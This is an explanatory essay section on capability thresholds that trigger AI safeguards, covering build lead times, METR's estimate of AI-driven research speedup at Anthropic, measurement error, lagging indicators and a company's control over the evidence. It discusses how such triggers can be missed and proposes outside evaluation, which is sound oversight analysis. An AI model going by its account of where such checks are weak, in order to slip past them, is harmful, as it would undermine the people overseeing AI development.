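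### Thresholds that set off safeguards

A measurement can guide a decision without anyone predicting a date. The operators of a flood barrier can close it when the river reaches a certain level, without knowing what year that will happen. Similarly, an AI company can make a promise that is conditional in Popper's sense, to strengthen security or pause a training run if a test result crosses a threshold.

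Such a promise still requires some forecasting, because safeguards take time to prepare. If a safeguard takes nine months to build and the time horizon doubles every 4.3 months, the horizon will grow about fourfold in that time. The company would have to start building the safeguard when the horizon is a quarter of the level it considers dangerous, or have the safeguard ready in advance.

Anthropic's threshold for AI research is the point at which AI compresses two years of progress into one. This is closer to the feared feedback loop than any software test score, but harder to measure. METR's interval for the acceleration at Anthropic is 1.5 to 2.8 times, so it doesn't establish whether the pace has doubled. The answer also depends on whether the definition counts only AI's contribution, which by itself would have raised the pace to just 1.7 times the old one, approximately.

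By a rough calculation, with measurement errors of that size, a company whose progress was really 2.2 times as fast because of AI would measure less than two about a quarter of the time and wrongly carry on. If the true speedup were 1.8, the company would measure more than two about as often and introduce safeguards too early. Lowering the trigger to 1.6 would reduce the chance of missing a true 2.2 to about 2%, but a company with a true speedup of 1.5 would then set it off about a third of the time. The choice of trigger depends on whether a needless safeguard or a missing one would do more harm.

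Another problem, METR notes, is that acceleration in test scores is a lagging measure, because researchers see it only after the improvements have reached a finished model. If progress has doubled in speed, a six-month delay lets a year's worth of progress at the old pace happen before the trigger goes off. Measures of how much research AI is doing could give an earlier warning, but they are harder to convert into an estimate of the speedup.

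The company also controls most of the evidence. It decides which surveys to run, how to define normal progress and what to publish, and crossing the threshold may cost it money. Anthropic's public report in August, for example, did not disclose that its private central estimate was just below two. When an estimate is that close to the threshold, small choices about method determine whether it crosses, and outsiders could not see those choices. This doesn't show that Anthropic chose its numbers to avoid the threshold.

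A stricter rule would fix the indicator and the method in advance, have an outside evaluator do the calculation, and require the safeguard unless the whole confidence interval lies below the threshold. With METR's interval of 1.5 to 2.8, a threshold of two for the overall pace would have triggered the safeguard. Companies would then have a reason to collect better data, because a narrower interval would be their only way to show the safeguard was unnecessary. The evaluator would also need a right to the data, since a company that can withdraw access can still prevent an unwelcome result.
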